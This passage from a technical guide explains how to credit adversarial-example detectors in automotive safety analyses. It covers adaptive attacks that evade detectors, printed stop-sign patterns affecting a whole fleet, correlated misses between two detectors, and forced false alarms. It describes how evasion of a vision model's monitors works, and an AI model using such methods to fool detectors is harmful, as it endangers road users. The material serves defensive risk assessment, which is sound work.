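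The same detector can score very differently in the two rows. At a 5% false alarm rate, Borji's Mahalanobis detector flagged 70% of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to its CIFAR-10 network, and 98% of images from an ordinary PGD attack. It flagged none of the images from the adaptive attack. A tester without an adaptive attack might have entered 98% in the attacked row. The adaptive attack kept the original label, so the 0% doesn't directly measure unflagged errors, but it is a good reason to leave the credit at zero until someone tests the detector against an adaptive attack that changes the label.

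Testing on more images doesn't solve the main problem in the attacked row, which is that a better attack might succeed. If an attack fails on all 300 test images, a standard statistical bound puts its success rate below about 1%, but that bound applies only to the attack tested.

### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a network makes 100 natural misclassifications per million camera frames, and its detector catches 90 of them. An attacker then causes further failures, and the detector catches none of them.

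| Attacked failures per million frames | All failures | Caught | Overall detection rate | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 101 | 90 | 89.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 200 | 90 | 45% | 110 |

With one attacked failure per million frames, the overall detection rate barely changes, and an analyst who saw only the 89.1% would probably conclude that the detector handles attacks well. With 100, the rate falls to 45% only because there are more attacks. In both cases, the detector catches natural errors equally well and is useless against attacks.

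The overall detection rate can rise even when the system gets worse. Suppose natural errors grow from 100 to 1,000 per million frames, while the detector still catches 90% of them and still misses all 100 attacked failures. The overall rate rises from 45% to 82%, although uncaught failures grow from 110 to 200.

How often attacks happen depends on whether someone has a motive, whether the tools are public and whether earlier attempts worked, and any of these can change within days. An analyst therefore can't rely on an estimated attack rate to avoid these problems. Even without attackers, failure probabilities are hard to estimate for software. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, explains that software, unlike hardware, has no reliable failure probabilities, so a quantitative risk estimate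 is usually impossible.

One printed pattern can also raise the failure rate of a whole fleet. Suppose 100,000 cars with the same network each drive for an hour a day and record 30 frames per second, for a total of 10.8 billion frames a day. Someone puts a pattern on one stop sign that 500 of these cars pass each day, and each car sees the sign in 60 frames. If the pattern works in every frame, it causes 30,000 failures a day, or about 2.8 per million frames across the fleet. An attacker would need only a printer to make copies for 100 similar signs, which would raise the rate to about 280 per million.

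Comparing neighbouring frames wouldn't reveal the error, because the pattern works in all 60 of them. Comparing readings from different cars wouldn't reveal it either. The attacked row should therefore have a feasibility rating instead of a frequency, and its description of the harm should cover every vehicle that could meet the same pattern.

### Two detectors and one attack

It is a mistake to multiply two detectors' miss rates unless their misses are independent. If each detector misses 10% of errors, the share that gets past both is 1% only under independence.

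The mistake is easy to make in an event tree, one of the 15 methods in the VDA guide. The team starts from an initial event, such as a sensor producing wrong data, and draws a success branch and a failure branch for each protective barrier. It can then assign a probability to each path. With two detectors as the barriers, the probability of the worst path is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

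For natural errors, the last factor could be from 0% to 100%, depending on how similar the detectors are, so the chance that both miss is between 0% and 10%. When an attack passes both detectors, both factors are 100%, so the chance that both miss is also 100%.

The illustrative system has 100 natural and 100 attacked failures per million frames. An analyst who applies the 1% miss rate to all 200 expects two uncaught failures. If the detectors are independent on natural errors but the attack passes both, 101 failures go uncaught, one natural and all 100 attacked, which is about 50 times as many as expected. Such attacks are realistic, since images built to evade TriScore also passed five other detectors at least 99% of the time.

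For the natural row, testers can count the errors that neither detector flags. For the attacked row, they need to run a single attack against the network and both detectors together.

FMEA makes shared causes easy to overlook. *FMEA application to ensure cybersecurity* (Balboena Bregalda, 2023) lists the method's focus on single failures among its main limitations. An adaptive attack causes a wrong label and also keeps the detector from flagging the input, so the analyst should enter the attack as one cause with one joint effect, not as two separate failures that rarely coincide.

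### Rating detection from 1 to 10

Carmakers and their suppliers usually turn such measurements into ratings. In the joint FMEA handbook from the VDA and its North American counterpart, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), detection ratings run from 1, when the ability to detect a failure is very high, to 10, when it is very low (AIAG and VDA, 2019).

Balboena Bregalda explains that this scale rates the chance of finding a problem before the customer receives the product, for example in a function or endurance test. It therefore doesn't suit a detector that runs while the car is on the road. According to the correction sheet in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック 初版 正誤票* (2020), a 7 means a new, unproven test method that comes early enough to modify the production tools before release. A team might reasonably give its adaptive test programme a good rating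 on this scale, but that rating doesn't measure how many attacks the detector will catch in traffic.

For detectors in use, the handbook has a supplement called FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR). According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, it rates frequency instead of occurrence and monitoring instead of detection. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard, has adopted the same two criteria.

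The monitoring rating is 10 if there is no monitoring, or if the monitoring and the response come too late. The deadline is the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a malfunction can lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. A detector that correctly flags a misread stop sign after the car has entered the junction gets a 10. The detector in the illustrative example should also get a 10 in its attacked row, because it catches no attacks. Its natural row can have a much better rating, such as a 2, and averaging the two to get a 6 would misrepresent both.

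The handbook also changed how teams combine the ratings. Under the older method of multiplying them, a deadly failure that was easy to detect could score no higher than a minor one. Quality Digest (2020) compares two production failures that both have an occurrence rating of 8. One has a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 3, and the other has a severity of 3 and a detection rating of 10, so both score 240. Inspectors would catch almost every case of the first failure, but any they missed could kill a customer, while the second could cause only a minor annoyance.

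VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describes the replacement, a table that assigns an action priority to each combination of ratings. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection, which limits how much a detector can lower the priority of the most dangerous failures.

A team that copies a monitoring rating of 1 from the natural row into the attacked row, and guesses that attacks will be rare, could still put a dangerous attack at the bottom of its list. In the corrected FMEA-MSR table, a failure with a severity of 9 and a frequency of 2 or 3 gets a low priority if monitoring is rated 1.

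FMEA-MSR also leaves out failures of the monitoring itself. Balboena Bregalda notes that these belong in the ordinary design FMEA if the team considers them necessary. Evasion is a failure of the monitoring, so the team needs to enter it there explicitly.

### Worksheets that combine safety and security

*Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) proposed Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA), a method for recording accidents and attacks in a single worksheet. For each component, the team lists failure modes and threat modes separately, then analyses the effects of both together. A failure mode has a cause, such as a worn part, while a threat mode needs a vulnerability and a threat agent who exploits it.

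The threat modes come from a standard list of six: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, denying an action, disclosing information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. FMVEA then estimates the attack probability by adding four scores from 1 to 3:

- the attacker's motivation
- the attacker's capabilities
- how easily the attacker can reach the system through a network
- how common the system's components are

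Schmittner and colleagues applied this to an engine test stand. In one scenario, an attacker impersonates a measuring device over a mobile network. A determined insider with little hacking skill scores 3 for determination and 1 for skill, and the connection scores 3 + 2, for a total of 9 out of 12.

A score of 9 doesn't correspond to any number of attacks per year. Schmittner and colleagues point out that the scale isn't calibrated against failure probabilities. They looked for better data in an experiment with decoy industrial control systems, which recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, but advised against using such figures in quantitative analysis. Multiplying an FMVEA score by a detector's miss rate would be meaningless, as it would be for a feasibility rating.

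The method also needs changes before it can handle a printed pattern. Such a pattern doesn't fit neatly into any of the six threat modes, because the attacker changes the scene without tampering with the camera's data. A camera without a network connection would get the lowest reachability score, although anyone can hold a poster in front of it. The example worksheet has columns for severity and attack probability but none for detection. A team could add "crafted input" as a seventh threat mode, score physical access as well as network access, and add a column for detection credit. The team would then have the two rows described above, with a shared analysis of their effects.

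Like ordinary FMEA, FMVEA examines one cause at a time. Schmittner and colleagues warn that it can miss multi-stage attacks, such as stealing a network's parameters and then using them to design a pattern. They suggest combining it with attack trees, which diagram the steps that lead to an attacker's goal.

### Forced false alarms

In another test-stand scenario, the attacker reports that a healthy device is in bad condition, and the plant stops work for unnecessary maintenance. Schmittner and colleagues rated this as marginal because the plant loses production time but no one is in danger. An attacker can similarly force a false alarm from a detector in a car, which can be far more serious if the car responds to a flag by braking hard in traffic.

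A false alarm can also be easier to force than an unflagged error. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an attacker who starts from a typical member of a class has to move 3.55 to get a wrong label past the detector at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 2.45 to set off the detector. If the developer tightens the threshold to a 20% false alarm rate, the distance grows to 4.21 for an unflagged error and shrinks to 1.79 for a forced alarm. Any credit gained by tightening the threshold therefore comes with a loss in the row for forced alarms.

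Forced alarms can also reduce the credit in the natural row. Suppose a system receives 10,000 ordinary inputs a day, its detector flags 5% of them, and reviewers can check 500 flags a day. If an attacker causes another 4,500 flags, the reviewers can check only one in ten. If they choose at random, the share of natural errors they catch falls from 90% to about 9%, although the detector still flags 90% of them.

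The severity of a forced alarm depends mainly on how the car responds. An attacker gains less if the car checks a map or a second sensor before braking than if it stops at every flag. The second sensor needs its own test, since the same pattern may mislead both. The check also takes time, and the car must still complete its response within the fault tolerant time interval.

### When to reassess

An attacked row is valid only for the attacker it describes. Suppose a hospital's image classifier receives pictures only from the hospital's own scanners, so an outsider would have to break into the network to alter one. If the hospital then lets other clinics upload files, someone at a clinic can choose every pixel value. The old row no longer covers the easiest attack, even though the classifier and its detector haven't changed.

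| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can submit files, or send many queries | Add an attacked row for that access |
| Someone publishes or steals the network's parameters | Remove any credit that depended on secrecy |
| Someone publishes an attack on the same type of detector | Repeat the adaptive test with that attack |
| The developer retrains the network | Repeat every test and certificate |
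| The developer changes the threshold | Recalculate all rows, including forced alarms |
| The system moves to a new place or gets a new camera | Repeat the natural test, and check the physical attacks again |

Credit in the attacked row can also expire even if the product doesn't change. Schmittner and colleagues expect the frequency of successful attacks to change as methods improve and knowledge spreads. They conclude that security measures have a much shorter lifetime than safety measures and need updating more often. Each attacked row should therefore include the date of its last adaptive test.

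### Four positions on credit under attack

People who use the two-row procedure can still disagree about how demanding to be. Suppose the best known attack always succeeds without the detector and succeeds on 60% of inputs with it. Suppose also that a certificate rules out evasion on 20% of inputs, and that the detector catches 90% of natural errors. The natural row is 90% under all four positions, but the attacked row differs.

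| Position | Credit in the attacked row |
|---|---|
| No credit under attack | 0% |
| Credit in proportion to the attack's difficulty | Up to 40%, or a lower feasibility rating |
| Credit only within a certificate | 20% |
| Separate safety and security accounts | None in the safety account; the security team decides |

The argument for giving no credit is that independent teams have repeatedly broken published detectors that had passed their developers' own adaptive tests, so the 60% in the example could easily become 95% after another month of work. A zero-credit rule is also simple to apply, and nobody can get around it by running a weak attack. It forces the team to look for safeguards that don't depend on the detector, such as a lower speed or a second source of information.

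The main objection to the zero-credit rule is that it treats all detectors alike. A detector that stops 40% of the best known attacks gets the same entry as one that stops none, so a developer who cares only about the worksheet has no reason to build the better one. The rule also ignores defences with a real secret, such as the hardened version of Gmail's file classifier. Zero is a sensible starting value, but keeping it regardless of the evidence would discard useful information.

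Security teams already rate how feasible an attack is, so giving a detector credit in proportion to how difficult it makes an attack fits the way they work. Few attackers have unlimited time and skill, so a detector that turns an afternoon's work into a six-month project probably deters some of them. The evidence that real attackers mostly use simple tricks supports this view.

However, an attack's difficulty is a poor basis for numerical detection credit. An attack that needs 18% more distortion doesn't become 18% rarer, and the extra distortion may be invisible, as it was with the dropout detector on CIFAR-10. A lower feasibility rating for the attack is easier to defend than a percentage, as long as the rating also reflects how easily others could copy the attack.

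If a certificate is required, the credit doesn't depend on the tester's skill. In the example, the 20% would still hold even if a new attack within the budget beat the detector on all the other inputs.

Critics can reply that certificates cover too little, since their budgets are usually too small to include a sticker. Certified methods can also be worse at ordinary detection, so a developer who pursues a certificate might lose more credit in the natural row than they gain in the attacked row. Certified credit is still the most durable kind when the proof matches what the attacker can do, but many attacked rows will include attackers that no available certificate covers.

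Supporters of separate accounts argue that a detector for unfamiliar inputs shouldn't have to stop attackers as well. Lorenz and colleagues take a similar view of research on OOD detectors. They propose four levels of testing:

1. strong standard attacks, with settings that don't weaken them
2. larger networks and more realistic data than CIFAR-10
3. a strategy for countering the attacks
4. adaptive attacks

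They want every new OOD detector to reach at least the first level, but not necessarily all four. They included the last level, withstanding adaptive attacks, for completeness and don't consider it "the ultimate goal for OOD detectors". This is a reasonable research priority because a detector that reliably notices unknown objects is useful even if an attacker can evade it, and Lorenz and colleagues found that detectors rarely do well on both natural and adversarial inputs. Separate accounts also let each team use its own methods, and the VDA guide likewise treats threat analysis and FMEA as separate methods.

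A research goal doesn't determine what an analyst may claim, though. A detector that has passed only the first two levels has been tested only against attackers who ignore it, so it earns no credit in a table row for attackers who take it into account. Lorenz and colleagues themselves conclude that current add-on detectors aren't ready for real-world use while they remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

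Separate accounts can also recreate the gap between the safety and security teams. Schmittner and colleagues warn that without a combined approach, teams may overlook security weaknesses that lead to safety-critical events. The two accounts should share an entry for each such event, and a named person should be responsible for the row that covers attacks. If the security team hasn't measured the joint evasion rate, the safety team should enter zero detection credit in that row.
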